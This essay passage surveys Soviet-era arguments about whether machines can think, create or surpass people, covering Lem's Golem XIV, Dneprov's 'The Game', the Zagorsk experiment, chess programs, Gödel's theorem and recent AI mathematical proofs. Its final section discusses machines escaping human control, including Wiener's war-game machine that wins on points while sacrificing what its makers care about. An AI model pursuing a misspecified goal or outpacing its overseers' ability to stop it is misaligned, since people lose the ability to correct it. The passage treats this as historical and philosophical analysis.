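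The remark about self-knowledge is the best part of Golem's argument. The comparison with algae treats the source of energy as the test of quality. A bird's wings would catch too little sunlight to power its flight by photosynthesis, so eating mice is a good solution for a bird. Golem admits that it cannot fit its proofs into human language and asks its listeners to accept its conclusions. The story is limited in what it can show, because Lem had to think of every argument his superhuman character gives.

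Golem then says that people can either accept the results of a higher intelligence without understanding them, and become children who never grow up, or rebuild their own minds until nothing recognisably human remains. They could also refuse both options, but they would feel like prisoners because they would know what they were missing. Golem expects them to rebuild their minds in small steps, so that no single step seems like the end of humanity. The first option leads to the same dependence that Lem had feared in *Summa*, though here the machine has no wish to govern anyone.

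### The levels above Golem

In the second lecture, Golem says that minds do not improve smoothly. It compares a growing mind to a balloon rising through layers of cloud, which it calls zones of silence. Inside a zone, the old way of thinking no longer works and the new one does not work yet. Golem says that natural evolution cannot cross a zone, because every intermediate animal would have to survive, and that the human brain stopped below the first one.

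Golem crossed its zone by dividing itself into a part that would change and a part that would do the rebuilding. It kept a rescue program in case the attempt failed, but later realised the program could not have saved it. Golem XIII tried another route and got stuck, which its builders took for a manufacturing defect. Honest Annie has crossed one more zone than Golem and no longer needs electricity. Golem can hardly communicate with her, just as people can hardly follow Golem.

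Golem says that no mind can work out beforehand whether a zone is a tunnel or a trap, because only a mind that had already crossed would have the necessary theory. Lem offers no evidence that such zones exist, and real machines need not progress in such steps. But in this argument the machine faces the same problem as its builders. Golem understands its own workings far better than its designers did, yet it cannot predict what it would become after the next crossing. Even if the designers had made it loyal, they would have known little about how its successor would behave.

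## Is thinking defined by what a system does or by how it arose?

Golem XIV lectures, argues and outwits its builders, so most readers assume that it thinks. Kolmogorov would have agreed, because he defined thinking only by what a system does. Kolman and Ilyenkov would probably have disagreed. All three were materialists, and none thought that a mind needs a soul.

Kolmogorov defined thinking by what a system does, much as anything that keeps time is a clock, whether it runs on a pendulum or a quartz crystal. Kolman and Ilyenkov thought its origin mattered too, much as a perfect copy of a banknote is still a forgery because the right bank didn't issue it. Kolman required a natural evolution, and Ilyenkov required a life among other people.

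### A computer made of people

The best-known Soviet argument against the functional definition is Anatoly Dneprov's story "The Game", which *Znanie – sila* published in May 1961, the month after Kolmogorov's lecture. *A Russian Chinese Room story antedating Searle's 1980 discussion* (hardproblem.ru, 2018) includes an English translation.

In the story, Professor Zarubin invites the 1,400 delegates of a congress of young mathematicians to play a "purely mathematical game" at Lenin Stadium. He arranges them in numbered teams on the grass and begins giving binary numbers to a delegate at the northern stand. Each player changes the number by a fixed rule and passes on the result. The narrator keeps only the first four digits and tells them to the girl in front of him. The day is hot and the game is dull, and she leaves before it ends.

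The next day Zarubin asks whether anyone knows Portuguese, and nobody does. He reads a Portuguese sentence aloud and tells them that they translated it into Russian the day before. Their translation says that people achieve the greatest goals through small but continuous effort, though the last word came out as nonsense because somebody had left early. The players had imitated the Ural, a Soviet computer. The Georgian delegation was the memory that held the program, the Ukrainians had the rules of grammar, and the Russian team had the dictionary.

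Zarubin draws his conclusion in three steps:

1. The players did everything that the Ural would have done to translate the sentence.
2. None of them understood the sentence or knew that they were translating.
3. Translating it therefore took no thought. If a machine made of mathematicians does not think, a machine made of valves and magnets does not think either.

A delegate named Golovin objects that a thought is the joint product of many nerve cells, none of which has thoughts on its own. Zarubin answers that, in that case, the air over the stadium must have been full of "machine superthoughts" that no player could know about, which he compares to something out of Hegel.

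He gave up too easily. No single player translated the sentence, yet Zarubin tells the players that together they did. The translation consisted of 1,400 people passing numbers in a certain order. If a group can translate when none of its members can, Zarubin needs a separate reason why a group could not understand. His own philosophy makes this harder, because he ends by calling thought a higher form of motion, and dialectical materialism holds that higher forms arise from parts that lack them.

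Golovin's objection does not prove that the stadium understood Portuguese. The stadium translated one sentence and could not have answered a question about it, so even a supporter of the functional definition could deny that it thought. It was also a very small machine. If everyone handled about 75 numbers, as the narrator did, the players passed on roughly 105,000 in four hours. A language model with 100 billion adjustable numbers does about 200 billion additions and multiplications to produce one short word. Even if each number passed counted as one such step, the players would need nearly 900 years without a break to do as many. Our intuition that nothing in a four-hour game understands Portuguese is therefore a poor guide to a system that performs about two million times as many steps.

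Zarubin also misuses Turing, citing him as saying that a person must become a machine to find out whether it thinks. Turing mentioned this view only to reject it, because it would also make other people's minds unknowable.

### Searle's version

Kirtchik calls Dneprov's argument very similar to the one John Searle published in 1980. In Searle's example, a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book written in English. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Searle meant this to show that digital computers can never understand language or think. Language Log's *Searle's "Chinese room" and the enigma of understanding* traces the idea behind both arguments back to Leibniz, who in 1714 imagined walking into a thinking machine as large as a mill and finding only parts that push one another.

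Searle's version deals better with Golovin's objection. Searle replied that the man could memorise the rule book and do all the work in his head. He still would not understand Chinese, and there would be no larger system outside him that might. Dneprov could not say this of 1,400 people who each did one small part. But Searle's reply is not conclusive. When the man says in English that he understands nothing, that is evidence about the abilities he uses to speak English. A different process in his head produces the Chinese answers, and if someone asked in Chinese whether he understood, the answer would be yes.

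Searle and Dneprov also disagreed about the brain. Azarov (2022), in *John Searle's Chinese Room, and Its Predecessor, a Short Story "The Game"*, explains that Searle regarded the brain as a machine that can think. Dneprov saw the brain as part of an organism, and he did not consider an organism a machine. This puts Dneprov closer to Andryushchenko than to Searle.

The Russian philosopher Petrunin, in *Искусственный интеллект как феномен современной культуры* (Artificial Intelligence as a Phenomenon of Contemporary Culture), complains that neither Searle nor his critics gave any reason to believe such a rule book could exist. The complaint was fair when only crude conversation programs existed. Programs now answer questions in fluent Chinese, although their "rules" are billions of numbers that no one could read as a book.

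### Four students from Zagorsk

Ilyenkov said that following rules is not enough for thought, which also requires an upbringing among people. He believed that a school for deafblind children in Zagorsk, near Moscow, had proved this. The psychologist Alexander Meshcheryakov (1923–1974), Ilyenkov's friend from his student days, did his main work there after the school opened in 1963. In *Awakening to Life*, Meshcheryakov (1974) wrote that everyone who had observed such children before they were taught found them helpless and without human behaviour or thought.

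Bakhurst and Padden (1991), in *The Meshcheryakov Experiment*, describe how he taught them:

1. The teacher begins with hunger. A girl named Nina, at least four years old, lay passive while someone fed her. Her teacher put a spoon in her mouth but held back the food until Nina took it with her upper lip. Progress of this kind took weeks or months.
2. Teacher and child dress and eat together, with the teacher guiding the child's movements.
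3. The child learns to continue once the teacher has begun, but gets stuck on the difficult parts. The two now have to coordinate, so the movements turn into gestures. A cupped hand raised to the mouth comes to mean "drink".
4. The teacher simplifies the gestures and then spells Russian words into the child's palm with hand shapes. Braille, speech and school subjects follow.

Meshcheryakov thought that shared activity first brought the mind into being and that language then grew out of it. Popular accounts of Helen Keller, the deafblind American writer, instead describe language as waking a mind that was already there.

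Four of his pupils graduated in psychology from Moscow University in 1977, and all went into research. One, Alexander Suvorov, later became a professor. Also in 1977, Ilyenkov named the four in *Kommunist*, the Party's theoretical journal, and wrote that such an education starts with no psyche, so teachers have to create one. He had concluded in 1970 that nothing in the higher functions of the human mind is innate.

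The four students' lives do not fit this account. Sorokin, Darinskaia and colleagues (2024), in *Zagorsk Experiment and the Fate of the Scientist*, give these details:

| Student | Sight | Hearing | Age on entering the school |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander Suvorov | Much worse by 4 | Declining by 9 | About 11 |
| Yuri Lerner | Lost at 4 | Lost at 7 | 17 |
| Natalia Korneeva | First problems at 2½ | Declining by 11 | 13 |
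| Sergei Sirotkin | Lost at 5 | Impaired from birth | 14 |

None of them was deafblind from birth, and all had years of sight or hearing to build on. The philosopher David Dubrovsky, Ilyenkov's chief opponent, writes in *Феномен слепоглухоты* (The Phenomenon of Deafblindness) that two of them kept some sight and the other two some hearing. Dubrovsky (2018) notes that Suvorov could travel around Moscow alone by public transport. Nobody had formed their minds from nothing, though their degrees were a great achievement for them and their teachers.

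Dubrovsky calls Ilyenkov's account a deliberate falsification. His most important witness is Sirotkin, who said in the late 1980s that Ilyenkov had knowingly hidden facts to keep the theory pure. Sirotkin and a colleague also reported in a paper that the students were threatened with being denied their diplomas if they took part in a book about their lives. Another philosopher, Yuri Pushchaev, thinks Ilyenkov was mistaken rather than dishonest. Meshcheryakov had published the case histories, and he and Ilyenkov both believed that a child who loses sight and hearing early falls back to the same starting point as one born without them. Bakhurst and Padden add that Ilyenkov was trying to get funding for Meshcheryakov's work, and that the Soviet press of the 1970s printed articles on such subjects only if they celebrated Soviet science. That may explain the boasting, but it does not answer Sirotkin's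 accusation. Sirotkin was there, although he had quarrelled with Ilyenkov.

The results would not have proved the theory even if the four had been deafblind from birth. A. A. Malinovsky pointed out in 1970 that they fitted the opposite theory equally well, that the children were born with the makings of a mind, which isolation had suppressed and teaching released. Bakhurst and Padden agree, and find it strange that Ilyenkov's later critics attacked his facts but accepted his inference.

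The results are even weaker evidence about machines. Every pupil had a human brain, so their success could not show whether a different kind of system might learn to think without a childhood. It did show that a person can take in a great deal of culture through the palm of the hand, which neither side in the machine dispute had denied.

### Ilyenkov against Dubrovsky

Dubrovsky was not a neutral judge. He and Ilyenkov had been arguing since 1968, when *Voprosy filosofii* printed Dubrovsky's article "Brain and Mind" and Ilyenkov's reply. They disagreed first about whether philosophy should ask how processes in the brain give rise to experiences. Dubrovsky thought it should, and that scientists might one day decipher the brain's code for particular experiences. Ilyenkov dismissed the problem as a leftover of positivism, meaning the habit of handing philosophical questions to natural science.

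Ilyenkov and Dubrovsky also disagreed about heredity. Ilyenkov held that personality depends entirely on social conditions. Dubrovsky argued that genes play a substantial, though not decisive, part, and cited the striking similarities between identical twins raised apart. Dubrovsky had the better evidence, and later research has strengthened it. Ilyenkov objected largely on moral grounds, which are not evidence about genes. He thought that talk of inborn talent gave schools an excuse to blame biology for their own failures, and that concern is a good reason to teach every child well.

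Ivanov, in *The mind-body problem and the problem of the ideal*, divides the dispute into two stages, the second of which was about the ideal. Dubrovsky used the word for subjective reality, what a person experiences from the inside, while Ilyenkov placed the ideal in what people do together. Ilyenkov's last statement of his position, *The problem of the ideal* (1979), came out after his death and was aimed mainly at Dubrovsky.

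The dispute had political consequences for Dubrovsky, although Ilyenkov was the one with a reputation as a heretic. In 1980, after Dubrovsky began telling audiences the facts about the four students, *Kommunist* accused him of openly revising the Marxist-Leninist view of consciousness. He says he kept his university post only because a well-connected editor defended him.

Bakhurst has since defended Ilyenkov's position on the brain. He argues that the person thinks, rather than the brain, and that a person's thoughts are wherever that person is, such as in a library or a pub. Dubrovsky replies that when Bakhurst sees the face of a woman he knows, a process in his brain carries the image, so one can attribute the image to the brain as well as to him. Bakhurst is right about how people normally speak, but his argument does not exclude machines, because one could equally say that the robot thinks,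 rather than its processor.

Dubrovsky's view leaves more room for a thinking machine than Ilyenkov's. If an experience is encoded information, the same information might exist in something other than nerve cells. He would still need to explain why information in a brain comes with experience when information in a book does not.

### What chess players look at

Two Soviet psychologists looked for the difference between people and machines in how each solves problems. In Tondl's terms, they compared the process as well as the result. One of them, Pushkin, criticized Newell and Simon's "maze model". He objected that Newell and Simon called their programs models of the mind but had relied on what people said while solving problems, without doing proper experiments on thinking.

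In the early 1960s Pushkin filmed the eyes of chess players as they searched for a winning combination. The players kept looking back and forth between the few pieces that mattered. If they had been testing one move after another, one might expect their eyes to follow each piece to its possible squares. Pushkin concluded that players first work out how the important pieces affect one another and build a changing mental model of the position. A person facing a new problem therefore widens the search before settling on an answer. He believed that railway dispatchers do the same, and he thought that Dmitri Pospelov's programs came closer to this than the American ones, though still not close enough.

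Oleg Tikhomirov, a psychologist at Moscow University, studied the same thing with his colleague Poznyanskaya. They recorded a strong player's eye movements as he chose a move in an unfamiliar position. In the first five seconds his gaze stopped about twenty times, mostly on important pieces, and often moved from one piece to another that attacked or defended it. He seemed to be taking in the position before considering any moves.

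These results counted only against the programs of the time. In 1969 Simon and his colleague Barenfeld used Tikhomirov's recordings to test a new program, PERCEIVER. The program went from each piece to the pieces that attacked or defended it, and its path across the board resembled the player's. Programmers could start to remove the difference between programs and players once psychologists had described it precisely.

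Another of Tikhomirov's findings is harder for a program to match. He and Vinogradov measured the electrical resistance of players' skin, which changes with emotion, while the players solved chess problems aloud. The change often came before a player named the right idea. Tikhomirov concluded that a feeling can mark a line of thought as promising before the person can say why. A program can do something similar by giving promising positions a high score before it has examined them fully. Experiments could test whether the score does the same job as the feeling, but not whether the program feels anything.

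### Machines that learned from culture

Language models are the closest thing yet to the machine that both sides were arguing about. They can sensibly discuss science and literature, which was Kolmogorov's example of a functional test, so by that definition they think. They learned to do so from what people have written, which fits Ilyenkov's claim that thought comes from culture. But Maidansky (2019) explains in *Мышление и язык в Логике Ильенкова* (Thought and Language in Ilyenkov's Logic) that, in Ilyenkov's theory, practical activity comes first and language develops within it. Language models began with text, and those that now carry out practical tasks learned to do so afterwards. To test whether the order matters, researchers could give unfamiliar practical tasks that no text describes to models trained only on text and to similar systems that had also learned by working alongside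 people. If the text-only models kept failing where the others succeeded, however much text they were trained on, Ilyenkov would have found something that thought needs. If both did equally well, his followers could still say that the text-only models merely imitate thought, but no test of performance could then support or refute their definition of thinking.

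## Can a machine do more than people put into it?

At the June 1962 Moscow conference on the philosophy of cybernetics, participants discussed whether a machine could surpass people in intellectual work, especially in creative tasks such as formulating new problems. According to the CIA, the physiologist Pyotr Anokhin argued that a machine can only solve problems people assign to it, using methods people put into it. Glushkov and the automation specialist A. A. Feldbaum answered that some machines already posed and solved smaller problems of their own while working on a large one.

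Anokhin made two claims, one about tasks and one about methods. Either could be true without the other, since someone can set a machine a task that nobody knows how to do. He could hardly have meant that people also put in the answers, because even a multiplication program gives answers its author has never worked out.

### The argument from unsolvable problems

Some authors believed that mathematics had already proved a limit on machines. Their argument depended on the idea of an algorithm, a finite list of exact instructions that solves every problem of some class without anyone using judgement. Long multiplication is one example. Tondl sorted problems into those with a known algorithm, those that probably have one nobody has found, and those for which mathematicians have proved that none exists.

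The best-known problem without an algorithm is the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop. Turing showed in 1936 that no program can answer this correctly in every case:

1. Suppose someone has written such a program, called Judge.
2. A programmer uses it to write another program, called Contrary. Contrary reads the text of any program and asks Judge whether that program would stop if it were given its own text. If Judge answers yes, Contrary runs for ever. If Judge answers no, Contrary stops.
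3. The programmer gives Contrary its own text. If Judge says that Contrary will stop, it runs for ever, and if Judge says that it will run for ever, it stops.
4. Judge is wrong either way, so no such program can exist.

Kurt Gödel had proved a related theorem in 1931 about formal systems, which derive theorems from fixed axioms by fixed rules. For any such system that covers ordinary arithmetic and contains no contradiction, he constructed a statement that amounts to "this statement has no proof in this system". If the system proved the statement, it could also prove that the proof exists, and would contradict itself. The statement therefore has no proof, which means it is true.

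A machine that derives theorems by fixed rules is a formal system, so it can never prove its own Gödel statement. A person who follows the reasoning can apparently see that the statement is true. Kolmogorov and Tondl both mentioned, without naming them, authors who concluded that machines can only work out the consequences of a system and that only people can find answers beyond it.

In the lecture that Berg and colleagues reprinted, Kolmogorov replied that this argument idealises thought so much that it could also be used to prove that people cannot think. It assumes that a person can answer any question correctly and that the brain can carry out formal calculations of unlimited length. He joked that to have such powers, humanity would have to settle the stars, spread its calculations through infinite space and leave them to its descendants.

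Tondl agreed that no machine will ever solve an algorithmically unsolvable problem, but pointed out that no person will either. He cited Engels, who had called human thought unlimited only on the assumption that humanity develops forever. Any actual person or period has limits. Tondl added that where no algorithm exists, people can sometimes get closer to a solution by successive approximation or trial and error, and that a machine can imitate these methods. A group at the Kazan Aviation Institute also found the argument from unsolvable problems unconvincing.

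The reply works well for the halting problem. For example, a programmer can write a short program that tests whole numbers one after another and stops only if it finds one that refutes the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Anyone who could tell whether any given program stops could therefore have settled the hypothesis immediately. Mathematicians had been trying to settle it for a century when Kolmogorov gave his lecture.

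The reply works less well for Gödel's theorem, because people seem able to recognise some truths that a given system cannot prove. But a person knows that the Gödel statement is true only if he knows that the system is consistent. That is easy to believe of school arithmetic, but nobody could tell by reading a program with millions of lines. A machine can also follow Gödel's reasoning, prove that the statement is true if the system is consistent, and add the statement to its axioms. The enlarged system has a Gödel statement of its own, but people who enlarge their axioms face the same difficulty.

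Gödel was more careful than those who used his theorem against machines. In a 1951 lecture at Brown University, he concluded only that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or some mathematical problems are unsolvable for everyone. The second possibility posed no problem for Kolmogorov and Tondl, who thought human powers were limited anyway. Tselishchev (2013), in *Незавершенность математики и абсолютно неразрешимые проблемы* (The Incompletability of Mathematics and Absolutely Unsolvable Problems), finds that Gödel's argument for human superiority remains incomplete. The theorem therefore gives no good reason to think that people can do mathematics that machines cannot, though it does not show that machines can match them.

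### Music from seventy songs

Kolmogorov was much more critical of the machines of his own day. He described a typical program for composing music, which draws on about seventy songs stored in the computer's memory. The program takes the first four notes of one song and finds every place in the collection where those notes occur in the same order. It picks one of these places at random and copies the next note. It then repeats the search with the latest four notes until it has a tune.

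He then considered programs that matched a different number of notes. Two songs almost never share seven notes in a row, so a program that matched seven would have to play the original song to the end. A program that matched only two would have so many notes to choose from that it would produce cacophony.

A rough calculation supports him. Suppose that each song has 100 notes, chosen at random from a scale of eight, so that the collection has 7,000 notes. Each of the 64 possible pairs of notes would occur about 110 times, and each of the 4,096 sequences of four notes about twice. But there are about two million sequences of seven, so the chance of finding a particular one would be about 1 in 300. Real songs are more repetitive than this, but there is still only a narrow range in the number of notes the program can match without producing either noise or copies. Kolmogorov was amused to read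 that such a program writes serious classical music when it matches more notes and modern jazz when it matches fewer.

His criticism applies to programs that look for exact matches. Language models also produce one short piece of text at a time based on what came before, but because they have learned general patterns, they can continue a passage that nobody has written before. Their output is therefore not limited to copies or noise, as the song program's was.

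Kolmogorov exempted the mathematician Rudolf Zaripov from this criticism. In 1960 Zaripov published a method for composing simple melodies on a Ural computer. He stored rules instead of songs, including rules for how a melody is divided into phrases, how far it may jump between notes and where it may end. The computer used random numbers to choose notes and rejected those that broke the rules.

Kolmogorov did not explain the exemption, but he probably made it because Zaripov had tried to say what makes a melody. Zaripov's program is a fair test of Anokhin's view. Zaripov supplied the method, as Anokhin would have expected, but he did not write the tunes, and they were not fragments of other people's tunes.

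Kolmogorov also raised an objection that applied to all machine music. He said that scientists did not yet know how beings that want music differ from beings that do not. Until they knew this, a composing machine would model only the outward features of composing. Improving the program would not resolve this objection, because a machine could write excellent songs without wanting to hear any.

### Kaissa and Pioneer

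Chess was a clearer test than music because there is no dispute about who has won. In 1966 and 1967, a program from the Institute of Theoretical and Experimental Physics in Moscow played four games by telegraph against an American program running at Stanford. The Soviet program won two and drew two. The American program examined only the few moves in each position that seemed plausible, roughly as a person does, while the Soviet program examined every legal move to a fixed depth.

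A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so looking five moves ahead, counting both players' moves, means examining 35^5, or about 52 million, final positions. A program can skip most of these without missing anything. Suppose it has found a move that keeps the game level, and then finds that a second move would let the opponent win a rook. It can reject the second move without examining the opponent's other replies. If it happens to consider the best moves first, it needs to examine only about 44,000 final positions. Kolmogorov had advised cyberneticians to look for problems that do not require an exhaustive search, and this method made some of chess feasible for machines.

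Members of the Moscow team later worked on Kaissa, which won all four of its games at the first world computer chess championship, in Stockholm in 1974. The Academy's AI researchers still did not count it as AI, because it did not choose moves as people do. According to Kirtchik, they also often excluded programs that generated music.

They had more sympathy for the approach of Mikhail Botvinnik, an electrical engineer and former world chess champion. Botvinnik wanted a program that reasoned as a chess master does. In the 1960s he described a master's play as a control system with three levels. The first deals with the path of a single piece towards its target, the second with the group of pieces that can help or hinder it, and the third with the whole position. His program, Pioneer, would consider only moves that made sense in these terms. He had government support and the help of a group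 of mathematicians, but he never produced a program that could compete. In 1979 he proposed using the model to plan repairs at power stations, and later to plan the national economy 15 and 25 years ahead. He gave up on the chess program only a few years before his death in 1995.

Kaissa and Pioneer are evidence against Germogen Pospelov's remark that a computer chess tournament is really a contest between programmers. If a program played well only because of the chess skill its programmers had put into it, Pioneer should have had a great advantage. Kaissa's programmers gave it a method of search and a way of scoring positions, but it found its moves by examining far more positions than they could. Pioneer's failure does not prove that copying a master is hopeless, since Botvinnik was working with slow computers and may have described his own thinking badly. But later programs clearly played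 better than the people who made them. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, which none of its programmers could have done.

The AI researchers' reason for excluding Kaissa fit their interest in human thought, but it did not help them predict what machines would achieve. Kaissa was good at winning chess games even though it was a poor model of how a person plays.

### Glushkov's algorithm of the obvious

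Glushkov wanted people and machines to work together in mathematics. Lyaletski and Verchinine (2010) write in *Evidence Algorithm and System for Automated Deduction* that his project for proving theorems by computer began in Kiev in the early 1960s and continued, with interruptions, for more than forty years. Lyaletski (2021) dates the programme in *Evidence algorithm and SAD systems* to 1970, when Glushkov announced it. "Evidence" in both titles is a misleading translation of the Russian word *ochevidnost*, which means obviousness.

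Mathematicians leave out the steps they expect their readers to find obvious. A textbook may say, for example, that because the square of a whole number is even, the number itself is even. The missing reason is that the square of an odd number is always odd. Glushkov wanted a program that could fill in such gaps. The project had four parts:

1. A formal language close enough to ordinary mathematical writing for people to use it comfortably.
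2. A definition of what the machine could accept as a single obvious step, which researchers would gradually extend.
3. A store of mathematical knowledge, since what counts as obvious depends on what one already knows.
4. A way for a person to help when the machine could not find a proof.

The work led to the SAD systems, which processed mathematical texts, first in Russian and later in English. A person supplied the main ideas of a proof, and the machine filled in the steps that were obvious to it. This suited the view that computers are tools, but Glushkov's plan set no limit on how much the machine might eventually fill in. The person would have to write less as the machine improved, and would only have to pose the question if the machine could prove the whole theorem.

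### The open problems of 2026

Machines have now solved some problems that mathematicians had failed to solve. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reports two results from 2026. In May, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie one unit apart. In July, a mathematician at Anthropic announced that the company's Claude Fable had found a higher-dimensional counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a problem in algebra.

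On 6 October OpenAI released its model's results on 372 open problems from most areas of mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63 per cent of them and solved special cases of another 27 per cent. Only 78 of the results were counterexamples. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, so it made no progress on more than nine in ten.

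A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, describes how Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved it in 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the code proves the right statement and that several independent checking programs accept it. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a LessWrong analysis from 2 December, djbinder (2026) calls AI "superhuman" at solving open problems. In the few months before, AIs, or people relying heavily on them, had solved dozens of such problems.

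These results refute Anokhin's claim about methods. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), a digest of reactions to the proof, reports that most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt, so no person showed the model how to solve those problems. The Riemann hypothesis is less clear, because Alpöge guided Claude for months. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that he chose a simpler setting to start in, and it credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

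The results also refute the common Soviet argument that computers can only reproduce existing patterns, unless one defines "reproduce" very broadly. A defender could say, with some truth, that the models merely recombine other people's ideas, as Kolmogorov's song program recombined tunes. For example, in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes finding a favourite trick of his own in OpenAI's solutions to two completely different problems.

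But Sauer calls the solutions "deeply creative", and recalls the saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks that they reuse. If recombining known ideas is not creative, little human mathematics is creative either. The comparison with the song program also fails, because almost any sequence of notes is a tune of some sort, but very few combinations of mathematical ideas make a valid proof.

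Glushkov claimed that a machine could be cleverer than any person or group, but not cleverer than society as a whole. He made this true by definition if society includes its machines. If society means only people, the claim is false for solving open problems, because the October model fully solved more than two hundred that humanity had not.

The theorems of Gödel and Turing still hold. They show that no single method can settle every case of certain problems, but a machine can still settle a particular case. For example, a machine that proved the Riemann hypothesis would also prove that the number-testing program described above never stops. The argument from unsolvable problems did not show which problems machines would solve, and Kolmogorov and Tondl were right to reject it as a limit on machines alone.

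It is less clear what the new results show about understanding. Torres notes that the checks on the Riemann proof establish that it is correct but don't explain it, and that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Glushkov planned for a person to have the idea and the machine to fill in the details, but here people have a complete proof and must still work out what its ideas are. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) thinks that mathematicians who understood the October papers could use the ideas to do many new things, and he considers this a reason to keep human understanding central. He allows that people might hand over understanding to AI as well. A question like Kolmogorov's about wanting music also arises here, because a proof does not show whether the machine that found it cared about the answer.

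Anokhin's claim about tasks has held up best. OpenAI chose the 4,000 problems, and Alpöge had wanted to prove the Riemann hypothesis since he was a student. Glushkov and Feldbaum were right that a machine can set itself smaller problems, since a long proof contains many intermediate results that nobody asked for. To test whether a machine can also choose the main problem, researchers would have to let it decide what to work on and see whether mathematicians found its questions worth asking.

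## Would machines that surpass people remain under control?

Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that people could choose all of a machine's tasks and still lose control of it, if it carried them out in ways they did not want and could not stop in time. The official view in the Soviet bloc was that machines were dangerous only in capitalist hands. Ilyenkov feared something else, and Kolmogorov and Glushkov said little about danger. Lem argued that people could come to depend on machines under any social system, without anyone meaning harm.

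### Ownership as the danger

The official answer came from Marx's *Capital*, which distinguishes machinery from the way capitalists use it. Marx wrote that machinery by itself shortens the working day and lightens labour, but that it lengthens the day and makes the work more intense when capitalists use it. Writers in the bloc applied the same distinction to computers. In 1953 Materialist praised Soviet computers while attacking American ones for guiding missiles, and in 1962 Kopřiva blamed talk of machines enslaving humanity on capitalist rulers and their press. On this view, the danger came from the machines' owners, so a society that owned its machines in common was safe.

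This is partly right, since whether automation makes workers richer or poorer depends a great deal on who receives the gains. In 1964 Wiener wrote in *God and Golem, Inc.* that unemployment caused by automation was no longer conjecture. His earlier book *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) came even closer to the official answer. It discussed a machine for governing society, which the French friar Dominique Dubarle had imagined in a newspaper review. Wiener feared that a group of people would use such a machine to control everyone else, not that it would seize power by itself. A Soviet philosopher could have shared this fear about a capitalist group.

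But ownership only determines whose goals a machine is given, not whether it will serve them properly. On 26 September 1983 the Soviet early-warning system reported that five American missiles were approaching. Its satellites had detected sunlight reflected from clouds, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the alarm was false. The system failed even though the state owned it and everyone involved wanted it to protect the country.

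In 1968, Berg and colleagues also reassured readers that even a machine that built improved copies of itself would be serving a purpose people had given it. Wiener's warning starts from the same assumption, but he worried that people would give machines the wrong purpose and the machines would carry it out exactly.

### People as parts of a machine

Marx also wrote that a craftsman uses a tool, whereas in a factory the machine uses the worker. Ilyenkov and his co-authors extended this to capitalism as a whole, which they described as a huge machine with people as its cogs. Ilyenkov was therefore more afraid of people becoming cogs than of humanlike machines.

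This danger can arise without a thinking machine, or even a computer. It might also outlast capitalism, since planners can treat people as components too. Ilyenkov could hardly say this openly, though his letter to the Central Committee came close.

One of the cyberneticians he opposed, Veniamin Pushkin, recognised a related difficulty. According to *The philosophical disability of reason*, Pushkin acknowledged a conflict between his view that cybernetic systems regulate themselves and his view that human beings should have priority in steering them. A system regulates itself less when a person has to steer it more.

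Lem shared some of Ilyenkov's worry, though he reached it through cybernetics. In *Summa Technologiae*, he points out that each part of a regulated system needs only the information its own job requires. This suits a machine or a living body, but people want to know what their whole society is doing and why, so a machine that governed them efficiently would keep them less informed than they wanted to be.

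### Kolmogorov and Glushkov on danger

In "Automata and Life", Kolmogorov addressed the fear that thinking machines would humiliate people, which is different from the fear that machines would harm people. He asked whether machines could want things, but not what people should do if a machine wanted something harmful. He mentioned Lem's "Friend" only as an example of imaginative science fiction. Esenin-Volpin's call for a science of how living beings ought to behave came closer to the question of control.

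Glushkov said that people would always choose the most general goals, but he hardly argued for it. His claim that machines belong to humanity's collective mind does not support this prediction, because an army can belong to a nation and still overthrow its government.

The steelworks had a more practical safeguard in its operator, who kept the final say. But Glushkov planned this only for "the beginning". As the machine's advice improved, the director would have less reason to keep a person at the controls, and the safeguard would weaken.

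### What Wiener warned of

Ten years after its cover picture of a computer in uniform, *Time* reported a warning from Wiener under the headline "Revolt of the Machines". According to the collection of quotations *Norbert Wiener*, he said that machines can and do overcome some of their designers' limitations. People could still criticise what a machine did, but they think so slowly that their criticism might come long after it was any use, and their control would then be "nullified".

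Wiener (1960) set out the argument at length in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* on 6 May. One of his examples is a machine that learns to play a war game using its makers' rules for what counts as victory. If the rules do not match what they want for their country, the machine may win on points while sacrificing everything they care about, including the country's survival. He also used the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, who orders a broom to fetch water and nearly drowns because he cannot make it stop. The broom is still following his order, so more obedience would not have helped.

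Wiener concluded that people who start a machine they cannot easily interrupt should be quite sure that its purpose is the one they really want. He also compared intelligent machines to slaves. A master wants a slave to be both clever and obedient, but Wiener argued that complete intelligence and complete obedience do not go together. Thirteen years later, Lem wrote of American generals who discover this conflict in their computer, Golem XIV.

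### How the warnings reached the bloc

Wiener went to Moscow seven weeks after the *Science* paper, for the first congress of the International Federation of Automatic Control, which ran from 27 June to 7 July 1960. The American computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum, who attended as a delegate, talked to leading Soviet specialists and concluded that their computer science was not far behind the West's and that the gap did not come from a failure to understand the principles. Wiener also visited the editors of *Voprosy filosofii*, the journal that had printed Materialist's attack seven years earlier. The journal published an account of the conversation and, the following year, an article by Wiener.

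Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings* appeared in Russian in 1958 under the title *Cybernetics and Society*, and a Georgian edition followed in Tbilisi in 1961. In a note to the Georgian edition, the publisher said that Wiener was trying to examine the social consequences of cybernetics. The book already contained the story of the monkey's paw, so readers in the bloc did not need an American journal to find his warning about machines that follow instructions literally.

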